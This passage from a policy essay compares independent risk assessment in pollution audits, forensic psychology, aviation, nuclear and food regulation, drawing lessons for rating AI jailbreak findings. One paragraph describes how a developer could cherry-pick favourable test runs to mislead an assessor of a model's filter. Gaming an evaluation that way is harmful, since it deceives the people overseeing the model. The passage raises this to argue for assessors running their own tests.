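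The remaining factories kept the old system, and towards the end the colleges repeated readings at a sample of those as well. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell in a narrow band just below the limit, against 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors knew the limit and reported readings slightly below it. An owner who lowers a risk estimate to 8% to stay under a 10% threshold is doing the same thing, but nobody can check that estimate by measuring the probability afterwards.

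Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

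Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor still profits from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat measurements, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor. Some false reporting continued after the reform. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

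For AI, this is good evidence about establishing a finding, because a second laboratory can rerun a jailbreak much as an engineering college can take a second reading at a chimney. It is weaker evidence about judging severity, which no instrument can measure and on which honest experts can differ.

### Experts who know which side hired them

American courts have a problem closer to rating severity. Some states can confine sex offenders after they have served their sentences if experts consider them likely to offend again. In real cases, experts hired by the prosecution tend to see more danger than experts hired by the defence. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such data can't show why. Working for one side may change an expert's opinion, or lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them.

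In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues tested experts whom lawyers had not chosen. They trained 118 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists for two days on two standard tests. Some weeks later, 108 returned for what they thought was paid work on a large legal case. The researchers randomly led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert first met a man presented as that side's attorney. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the attorney made slightly slanted but realistic remarks and hinted at future work. The experts then scored the same offenders from the same files for $400.

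One of the tests was the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy on which a score of 30 is the usual threshold for danger. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, compared with under 3% expected by chance. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations.

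The second test, the Static-99R, leaves less to the expert's judgement, and the gap on it was smaller. Rating an AI jailbreak is more like scoring the PCL-R, and probably leaves even more to judgement, because the industry has no agreed scale. Even with a structured test like the Static-99R, experts can be biased when they explain what a score means. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a post on a forensic psychology blog, describes research on experts who gave identical Static-99R scores. Those on the prosecution side were far more likely to interpret the scores using reference figures for high-risk offenders, which made an offender with the same score look more dangerous.

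Some, but not all, of the experts in the experiment favoured the side that had hired them, and those who did were mostly unaware of it. When Murrie asked who was most prone to this bias, older experts named younger ones and public employees named private practitioners. An assessor's sincere assurance that money doesn't influence her is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't.

Later experiments have been less clear-cut. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people in Germany, over half of them still students, an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility didn't differ significantly, but those hired by the defence picked out more evidence against it than those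 hired by the victim's lawyer. Half of the participants also used a structured method from intelligence analysis for testing rival explanations against each piece of evidence, which made no significant difference.

The effect may not be as large in AI as it was among Murrie's experts, who heard a slanted briefing from a lawyer they hoped would hire them again. But Katie Moussouris was in a fairly similar position in June 2026, since Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. Murrie has suggested that courts appoint more experts themselves, according to PBS's *Can juries rely on forensic experts?*. That seems sensible, although the German study offers little direct support for it. The participants hired by the court fell between the other two groups in their choice of evidence, but did not differ significantly from either.

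### What a second assessor adds

Even an unbiased assessor makes mistakes. Suppose an assessor recognises 90% of real risks as real and wrongly flags 10% of harmless findings. If two such assessors work independently and the decision-maker acts only when both flag a finding, they jointly catch

0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of real risks

and wrongly flag

0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless findings.

The second assessor has cut false alarms to a tenth of what they were but raised the share of real risks missed from 10% to 19%. The decision-maker could instead act when either assessor flags a finding, which would catch 99% of real risks but wrongly flag 19% of harmless findings.

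The best rule depends on how many of the findings are real. The table gives the total loss from 1,000 findings, using the earlier values of 100 for each withdrawal and 1,000 for each real risk that is missed.

| Share of findings that are real | One assessor | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13,600 | 6,400 | 20,800 |
| 10% | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 30% | 64,000 | 82,000 | 46,000 |

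Requiring both assessors to agree halves the cost when real risks are rare, because it prevents many needless withdrawals, but it is the worst of the three rules when real risks are common. When 10% of findings are real risks, the second assessor makes no difference to the total cost. There are then nine harmless findings for every real one, and missing a real risk costs nine times as much as a false alarm (1,000 for the harm, minus the 100 a withdrawal would have cost). Advice to get a second opinion is therefore incomplete without a rule for what to do when the assessors disagree.

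All of this assumes that the two assessors err independently. If they always make the same mistakes, they jointly flag 10% of harmless findings, just as one assessor would. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they jointly flag 5.5%, halfway between that 10% and the 1% for independent errors. Assessors' errors can easily be correlated if they read the same summary from the owner, run the same test or hope for work from the same client.

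Two of Murrie's defence experts would often have agreed with each other, but their agreement would have been weak evidence. Agreement between a prosecution expert and a defence expert that an offender is dangerous is more convincing, because they have opposite biases. Likewise, if Anthropic's reviewer and the government's had both called the Fable 5 bypass minor, that would have been stronger evidence than two reviewers from the same side agreeing.

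### Can anyone separate the facts from the decision?

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz published a plan to use opposing experts in this way for public controversies (Jurs, 2010, *Science Court*). Decisions about new technology mix scientific questions with moral and political ones, and Kantrowitz wanted a separate institution to deal with the scientific questions first. Advocates for each side would argue before scientists who had no part in the dispute, and these judges would rule on the facts but not on what to do about them. Kantrowitz distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members often had preconceived views and little public accountability.

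Journalists called the plan the science court. A White House task force took it up in 1976 and had the advocates begin by listing the facts they agreed on. Critics called the plan authoritarian, or in one case "profoundly naïve, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable". It lost political support after Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and nobody tried it at full scale.

There were small trials, though. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes one that Mazur refereed, about whether high-voltage power lines endanger health. Scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked those who feared a hazard to list their factual claims, then sent the list to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The first group revised the list, and the opponents found the new version much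 better. Kantrowitz ran similar exercises on the leaked chemicals at Love Canal and on missile defence. In each case the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than they had thought, and they could usually discuss the facts without arguing about policy.

Mazur also came to doubt that the court needed judges. Nobody could answer the questions that remained at the end with the available data, and a judge could only have pointed that out. Missing data may be less of a problem for AI findings, because an assessor with access to the model can often produce it within days. Mazur noticed too that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side always had to be pushed into one. If that holds for AI, a voluntary procedure will fail in the cases where one party already has what it wants.

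A committee of the US National Research Council examined the same problem inside government agencies. Its 1983 report on chemical hazards, known as the Red Book, is often cited as an argument for separating risk assessment from risk management, the choice of what to do about the risk. In the closing chapter, *Recommendations*, the committee did ask agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct. It warned that if people even suspect that economic or political considerations shaped an assessment, the decision based on it may lose legitimacy.

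But the committee declined to recommend separate organisations. It had surveyed how agencies arranged the work and found "no clear evidence" that separating the staffs kept policy out of the science. Separation also had drawbacks, since assessors need to know which options are under consideration and decision-makers need to know how uncertain the science is. The European Union, by contrast, later set up a separate food safety authority.

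Instead, the committee wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before each major decision, including a decision not to regulate, and to have independent scientists review it first. The reviewers could not work for the agency, have a significant stake in the substance or have taken a public position on it. The agency would not have to accept their verdict, but it would have to respond to any important criticism. In an emergency, the agency could act at once but would have to submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards.

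The Red Book and the Gujarat experiment do not conflict, because they concern different separations. In Gujarat, the researchers made the assessor independent of the party under inspection. The Red Book committee was considering whether to separate the assessor from the agency that decides. Strong experimental evidence supports the first kind of separation, but the only evidence on the second is an inconclusive survey. The case for separating a government's testers from its decision-makers therefore rests more on the threshold arithmetic and on public trust than on any measured improvement.

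A deeper objection is that judging severity involves values, so nobody can assign the facts to one body and the values to another. The National Research Council itself moved towards this view in *Understanding Risk* (1996), which argued that the people affected by a risk should help to frame the analysis from the start, because experts' choices about what to measure already favour some concerns over others. Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulators, argued that advisers and agencies negotiate where science ends and policy begins.

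Severity ratings for AI involve value judgements. Suppose one jailbreak is certain to help thieves steal $100 each from 1,000 people, and another has a 1% chance of helping someone shut down a hospital's computers. No experiment can establish which is worse. Even estimating the probability of harm depends partly on judgement, for example about how much effort to expect from an attacker when there is no data.

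Mazur replies that the separation only has to remove the values on which the parties disagree. Both sides think illness is bad, so they can still investigate whether chemicals from Love Canal made the neighbours ill. This approach works well for establishing whether a jailbreak reproduces and for assessing uplift, but less well for comparing thefts with a hospital shutdown, where people dispute the values themselves.

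The Red Book committee conceded from the start that no assessment can be entirely free of policy. It proposed writing down the value judgements and settling as many as possible in general guidelines before a particular case comes up. For AI, an accountable body could decide in advance how to weigh a small chance of a disaster against many certain small losses, and an assessor would then apply those weights without adding her own. The body would set the weights without knowing whether they would later hurt Anthropic or one of its rivals. But new models may cause kinds of harm that nobody considered when writing the guidelines, and the assessor would then have to rely on her own values.

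## How does aviation divide investigators, regulators and manufacturers?

In American aviation, one agency investigates why an aircraft crashed and a different one decides what to change. Congress required this separation in transport after learning that officials had pressured crash investigators who worked inside the department they sometimes had to criticise. The Red Book committee, however, found no clear evidence that separating assessors from decision-makers in this way improves the assessments.

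| Party | What it does | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Investigates accidents, determines the probable cause, recommends changes | Make safety rules or ground aircraft |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Approves designs, makes and enforces rules, grounds aircraft, helps to gather facts after an accident | Take part in determining the probable cause |
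| Manufacturer | Supplies evidence and engineers, proposes findings, designs and carries out fixes | Write the probable cause |

The NTSB therefore both establishes the facts and judges them, but has no say over the remedy. (It does hear appeals against FAA enforcement, including emergency orders, which is a separate job.)

### Why the NTSB left the Transportation Department

Congress created the NTSB in 1966 and called it independent, but placed it inside the new Department of Transportation, which handled its staffing and budget. The FAA belonged to the same department and was headquartered in the same building. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that ended this arrangement, describes attempts by the FAA and the White House to influence the Board. In October 1970 the FAA's two most senior officials asked the Board to let the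 FAA revise accident reports before publication. They disliked a forthcoming report that held the FAA partly responsible for a mid-air collision that killed more than 80 people. The Board refused. White House aides later pressed its chairman to get rid of the executive director, a Democrat. They also sent in a general manager with no background in aviation safety, who told staff he had come to "straighten the Board out".

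In 1973 the chairman relayed a warning from a department official to some of his colleagues, and accounts of it differ. One colleague wrote that the chairman had said Republican members would be "disciplined" if they supported a passage on the Board's independence in its annual report, and that the Board should avoid criticising the FAA in public. Another said he had not used the word "disciplined" with her. The chairman said that the official had soon told him to ignore the threat, and that it had never concerned accident reports.

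The committee concluded that appearing independent matters as much as being independent. If people think the Board is part of the department, they won't trust its findings when it clears the FAA.

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made the National Transportation Safety Board a separate agency from April 1975. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party, and the President may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Board sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so Congress can see what the White House has cut. These protections did not prevent President Trump from dismissing the Board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. Brown sued.

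It is hard to say how much the move improved safety. The committee gave the Board part of the credit for aviation's comparatively good safety record, but the Board had made that contribution while it was still part of the department.

### What Annex 13 requires

Most countries have accepted a similar division. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 13, countries investigate solely to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Each country must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere.

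The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture may each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. Those countries have 60 days to comment on the draft final report. The investigators must then either amend the report or append the comments if the commenting country wants. A country that objects therefore can't block the report, but readers should learn of its objection. ICAO can't force countries to comply with its standards, and countries may formally declare that they depart from a standard.

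### How a manufacturer helps without judging itself

The NTSB has only a few hundred employees and can't keep an expert on every part of every aircraft, so it invites companies and other organisations to join an investigation as parties. To be invited, their staff or products must have been involved and they must have useful technical knowledge. The parties usually include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right.

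An NTSB investigator leads the investigation and divides the work among groups covering areas such as the engines, the aircraft's structure and the flight recorders. Employees of the parties work in these groups under an NTSB chair, examining wreckage and agreeing on a record of the facts. The parties may not send lawyers or insurers, or release information about the investigation without approval. NTSB staff then analyse the evidence without the parties. A party may submit its own proposed findings and probable cause, which the NTSB publishes, but only the Board's members vote on the final findings and probable cause.

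The investigation of a Boeing 737-9 accident showed how much the Board depends on the manufacturer. In January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out soon after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon. Two months later, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not named the employees who worked on such doors. Boeing then supplied the names but could find no record of the work. In June 2024, a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased details and speculated about the cause. In response, the Board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information, though Boeing remained a party to the investigation. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, investigators found that four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

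The Board reached a verdict unwelcome to Boeing even though Boeing took part in the investigation, which is evidence in the system's favor. But a party can still influence the facts it helps to collect, and it may expect to be sued over the same accident. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, raised this conflict of interest in a review around the turn of the century and urged the Board to use more independent experts. The problem persisted, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (2006) discussed both lobbying of Board officials and the use of impartial outsiders on investigation teams.

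### What happens to a recommendation

The NTSB can't compel anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Transportation Secretary must answer them. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary 90 days to tell the Board in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The Board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. The statute does not require manufacturers or airlines to reply.

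In July 2026, a Department of Transportation (2026) order shortened the deadline to 30 days for recommendations the Board marks as urgent. It also requires the FAA and the department's other agencies to meet with the Board at least quarterly and to tell the department's leadership about any impasse, including one over the cost of a regulation.

Recipients eventually carry out most of the Board's recommendations. By August 2024, they had carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations that the Board had closed, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. In 2025, the latest year covered by the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the Board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 88%.

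Both figures cover all forms of transport, and both make the results look better than they are. The rate leaves out recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years, so an agency can put off a decision without lowering the rate. A revised maintenance manual also counts as much as new equipment for every airliner.

### The 737 MAX

The NTSB's independence matters mainly after an accident. The FAA has to approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft carries passengers, and the separation is much weaker at that stage. The FAA lets qualified employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. They know the design, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to replace them. But the manufacturer pays them, and in a 2016 Boeing survey 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure.

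The Boeing 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA delegated much of the review of MCAS to Boeing. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers concerned did not learn of the change. Boeing also rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The required safeguards depended on this severity rating, so Boeing's own judgement allowed it to let MCAS rely on a single sensor at a time.

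On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the system. The FAA did not publish this estimate and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people on board.

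China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That day Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump to vouch for the aircraft, and the FAA said its review had found no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, hours after Canada did, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

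The regulators that acted sooner had no better evidence than the FAA, but after two new aircraft of the same type crashed shortly after take-off within five months, they were prepared to ground the rest until somebody could explain why. The FAA wanted evidence of a link first. It had also approved the design, so a grounding would reflect badly on its own work. China's trade dispute with the United States may have influenced its decision, but it's hard to explain the decisions of Britain, Australia and Singapore that way. Because the regulators had different interests, their agreement was better evidence than any one regulator's verdict, as with experts hired by opposing sides.

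The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. The next month, Congress tightened the rules on delegation. The FAA must now approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act for it. Before it delegates work on the most critical systems, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA still couldn't do all the work itself.

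### Eighteen years of asking

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB blamed the FAA for allowing helicopters close to the airport with no safeguards to separate them from planes, and for failing to review its data and act on recommendations to move the helicopters (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The helicopter route passed as little as 75 feet below the jet's approach path. The Board counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

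Since February 2008, the Board has also pressed for a requirement that aircraft carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them and might have helped. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but they need not carry ADS-B In. The Board repeated its request in 2021, after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska. The Air Current describes the correspondence that followed. The FAA agreed that such systems contribute to safety but preferred to encourage airlines to install them voluntarily. The Board objected in 2022. Almost a year and a half later, the FAA replied that its existing rules were adequate, and it repeated this in 2024.

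The Board thinks earlier adoption would have prevented the crash, but nobody can be sure. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* notes that the helicopter's ADS-B Out was off. The jet's pilots therefore could not have relied on its broadcasts, but a receiver in the helicopter could still have shown its crew the jet.

The FAA also had a legitimate reason to hesitate. It generally has to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, whereas the NTSB can recommend whatever would make flying safer. Some refusals are therefore a sign that the division of roles is working. In this case, though, the FAA gave the Board only a brief statement that its rules were adequate, and no deadline required it to reconsider.

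Action came much faster when the decision-maker agreed with the Board. In March 2025 the Board issued urgent recommendations about helicopter traffic near the airport, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. The Board issued its final report and 50 recommendations in early 2026. The FAA replied to its share in May, on the last day of the 90-day window. It said it had fully addressed seven and would start writing a rule on ADS-B In, but gave no timetable for the rule. In July Homendy said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps, according to the NTSB. The FAA's head told Shepardson that the agency could require ADS-B In without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

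Congress has also been slow, and nearly two years after the collision the requirement to carry ADS-B In is not yet law. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to require it. The bill then fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure, after the Pentagon had withdrawn its support, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The House passed a rival bill in April 2026. On 17 November the leaders of the responsible committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. By early December, lawmakers had not settled the provisions on military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

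Giving the NTSB the power to issue orders would create a conflict of interest. The Board could blame the FAA for the helicopter routes because the Board had not approved them. If it made the rules, it would sooner or later have to investigate a crash that one of its own rules had helped to cause. Giving the FAA a stronger duty to respond would avoid that problem. For instance, Congress could require the FAA to publish a full cost-benefit analysis whenever it refuses a recommendation, and to revisit the refusal after a similar accident.

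### What AI could borrow

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, much as the NTSB was part of the Department of Transportation in 1970. If senior Commerce officials asked CAISI to soften a report, the public would probably never find out. Congress could move CAISI out of the department without giving it any power over AI companies.

The party system shows how an investigator can use the knowledge of people with a conflict of interest. Amazon and Anthropic could both have helped a neutral investigator rerun the tests, and each could have published a proposed severity rating without voting on the final one. The Commerce Department could have supplied intelligence on the same terms. But the investigator would have needed access to the model even if Anthropic refused. The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records, whereas the US scheme for testing AI models is voluntary.

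A duty to give reasons would also be easy to apply to AI, but the deadline would need to be much shorter, since the whole Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days. Other governments could act as a check, as foreign regulators did on the FAA, if they could test the model themselves.

The NTSB's main weakness as a model for AI is that it mostly starts work after people have been hurt. Even its urgent recommendations on the Washington collision took about six weeks, and its final report took a year. Amazon's finding concerned harm that might happen, so the closer comparison is the approval of a new aircraft, which still relies heavily on the manufacturer's own staff. A proposed US board for cyber and AI investigations would do little about such a finding if it could act only after an incident.

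Crash investigators also start with wreckage, flight recorders and a harm that nobody disputes, and they have decades of agreed methods for tracing its causes, but they still sometimes disagree. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the false sensor reading in the 2019 crash on an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. The NTSB published its comments on its own after Ethiopia failed to append them properly to the final report.

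AI researchers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, but they can give it the same request thousands of times, which no crash investigator can do with a flight. Findings may therefore be easier to establish in AI than in aviation, as long as the owner keeps that version of the model. Judging their severity will usually be harder, because there may be no victims to count.

Grounding an aircraft works because few companies build airliners, every design needs approval and regulators know who operates each plane. Few companies build frontier models either, and a government can stop access to a model that runs only on its owner's servers, as one did with Fable 5. But some developers publish their models' weights, and once people have downloaded them, no regulator can take the copies out of use.

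## How do nuclear, food and drug regulators keep judgements of risk independent?

Regulators of reactors, food and drugs usually have to judge a danger before it has hurt anyone. They have tried three kinds of separation. Most countries have promised to keep their nuclear regulators apart from the bodies that promote nuclear power. In the European Union, one body gives scientific advice on food and others make the decision. In many drug trials, an outside committee sees the results before the manufacturer does.

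### Regulators who also promote

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced it, writes on its *History* page that the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back a new industry. The AEC's regulators did not control their own safety research, which the division that developed reactors paid for and directed. Hearings in 1972 on emergency cooling systems revealed publicly that some of the AEC's own experts doubted the systems would work as well as the agency assumed.

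President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development. That agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

Other countries later promised to do something similar. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped governments draft the *Convention on nuclear safety*, which took effect in 1996. Article 8(2) requires "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Members review each other's reports, but the treaty has no penalties for a country that does not comply.

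The NRC credited the American split with "ensuring credible oversight" in a blog post (NRC, 2014), but it is hardly a neutral judge. Four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The United States has had no comparable accident since. Tougher regulation after 1979 probably helped, and the industry's own safety organisation may have too, but serious accidents are too rare to measure the effect of one reform.

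The NRC can also be lenient with a plant even though it has no duty to promote nuclear power. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, to check for cracks around the top of the reactor vessel. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March workers found that acid had eaten through the vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money, but the NRC's chairman disputed this.

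### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan had joined the Convention, but its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. IAEA reviewers still found in 2007 that NISA was effectively independent, and suggested only that the law make this clearer.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and could use the Diet's powers to obtain documents. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), describes the accident as man-made and the independence of NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, as "a mockery". NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching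 the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had not acted on this risk, but gave the company no specific instructions to do so.

NISA had told power companies that they didn't need to plan for a total loss of power because it was so unlikely. Only afterwards did it ask the companies to write the justification for this view. The commission had to invoke its legal powers to obtain the evidence, after NISA ignored several requests for it.

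The commission also blamed NISA's lack of expertise, which made it dependent on the companies it supervised. It warned that renaming institutions or replacing people would not be enough. In 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) outside the industry ministry. The NRA has been much stricter than NISA. Many reactors have stayed shut for years while it reviewed them, and in 2024 it refused for the first time to let one restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

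But the NRA still relies on data from the companies. When Chubu Electric sought to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, in an area prone to very large earthquakes, it told the NRA that it had randomly collected 20 sets of seismic data and chosen one close to the average. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it had actually asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 sets, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. The NRA broadly accepted the company's earthquake estimate in 2023. *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* explains that the NRA learned of the fraud from a whistleblower in February 2025 and at first kept quiet, partly to protect the whistleblower. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that Chubu overwrote data after the investigation began and that the NRA's chairman suspects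 a cover-up.

An AI developer could mislead an honest assessor in the same way. Suppose a model's filter fails badly, but by chance 5% of test runs make it look good. If the developer does 1,000 runs, it will have about 50 favourable runs and can submit 20 of them without falsifying any. The assessor therefore has to run the tests itself, or at least know how many the developer ran.

### The American separation under strain

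The 1974 law still separates the NRC from the Department of Energy, but the separation has weakened in practice. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner who had spoken out for the agency's independence. No president had fired a commissioner before. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* quotes Seth Cohen, then a lawyer at the Department of Energy, telling colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". More than 400 people have left the NRC since Trump returned to office. The agency hired nearly 60 people in his first year back, compared with nearly 350 in Biden's last year.

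The Department of Energy also has a programme to build experimental commercial reactors and writes their safety requirements, so it is both promoter and safety regulator for these reactors, as the AEC was. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the department had cut about two-thirds of the pages from those requirements and shared the new versions with the companies involved but not the public. The department said the cuts would help innovation without endangering safety and that it expected to publish the rules later in the year.

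Under a rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed in 2026, companies applying for a commercial reactor licence may reuse test data and analysis from Energy and Defense Department projects. Critics fear that the NRC will rely on those departments' judgement. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC says that it will still review every application independently and that its safety standards have not changed. Reusing this material seems a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, provided the NRC has enough experienced staff to find the mistakes in it.

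The NRC also decided in March 2026 to reduce its routine inspections. Together with other changes, this cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by the improved performance of existing plants since 2000. In Nilsen (2026), *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane instead compared the NRC's loss of independence to the situation in Japan before Fukushima. The NRC's supporters are right that excessive caution can also do harm, since delaying a safe reactor can mean burning more coal or gas. But a regulator's approvals are little evidence that a reactor is safe if the regulator can't refuse the president.

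### When the regulator's own staff disagree

Even an independent agency can ignore its own experts, so the NRC lets any employee who disagrees with an established agency position file a "differing professional opinion". Under the agency's directive (NRC, 2023), a panel of normally three members reviews the opinion, and the employee may suggest candidates for one seat. Where possible, the panel should exclude anyone who helped to form the disputed position. Its chair normally comes from a different office and cannot be the employee's direct boss. The panel and the employee first agree on a written summary of the issues, so that the panel can't answer an easier question than the one the employee asked. The panel is not allowed to consider the employee's motives.

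The panel's report is only advice. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. An employee who loses can appeal to the NRC's top manager, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. The office head is therefore still close to judging their own case, but has to respond to a report by independent colleagues.

In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal the next year. The procedure did force the agency to answer him. The rejection doesn't show that the procedure failed, because he may have been wrong.

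Delay was a bigger problem. The NRC aimed to decide within 135 business days, or about six months, but did not always do so. In March 2026 it cut the target to 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now screen each case for its importance to safety and work on it full time. Two trials of a related procedure, for disagreements about drafts, took 7.5 business days on average. The NRC's top manager, Mike King, says that many past disputes had little to do with safety and that reviews will stay thorough.

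Employees use the two procedures only about ten times a year or less, so there will be little data to check this. Whoever screens the objections might mark a serious one as unimportant, which is the judgement the employee is disputing. Still, the new timetable suggests that a panel could review a disputed AI finding in weeks. CAISI could offer its testers the same right when they think their managers have rated a jailbreak too high or too low.

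### Scientists advise and politicians decide

Europe reorganised its food regulation after the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, and the ministry behind those assurances was responsible for both farming and food safety. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people.

The EU set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) through Regulation 178/2002. EFSA's panels of outside scientists assess a risk and publish their opinion, but they cannot ban anything. The European Commission and the member states make that decision, and they must take EFSA's opinion into account. They may also consider other legitimate factors, such as whether a ban is feasible, and Article 7 lets them take provisional measures while the science is uncertain. For genetically modified food, the Commission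 has to explain any departure from EFSA's opinion.

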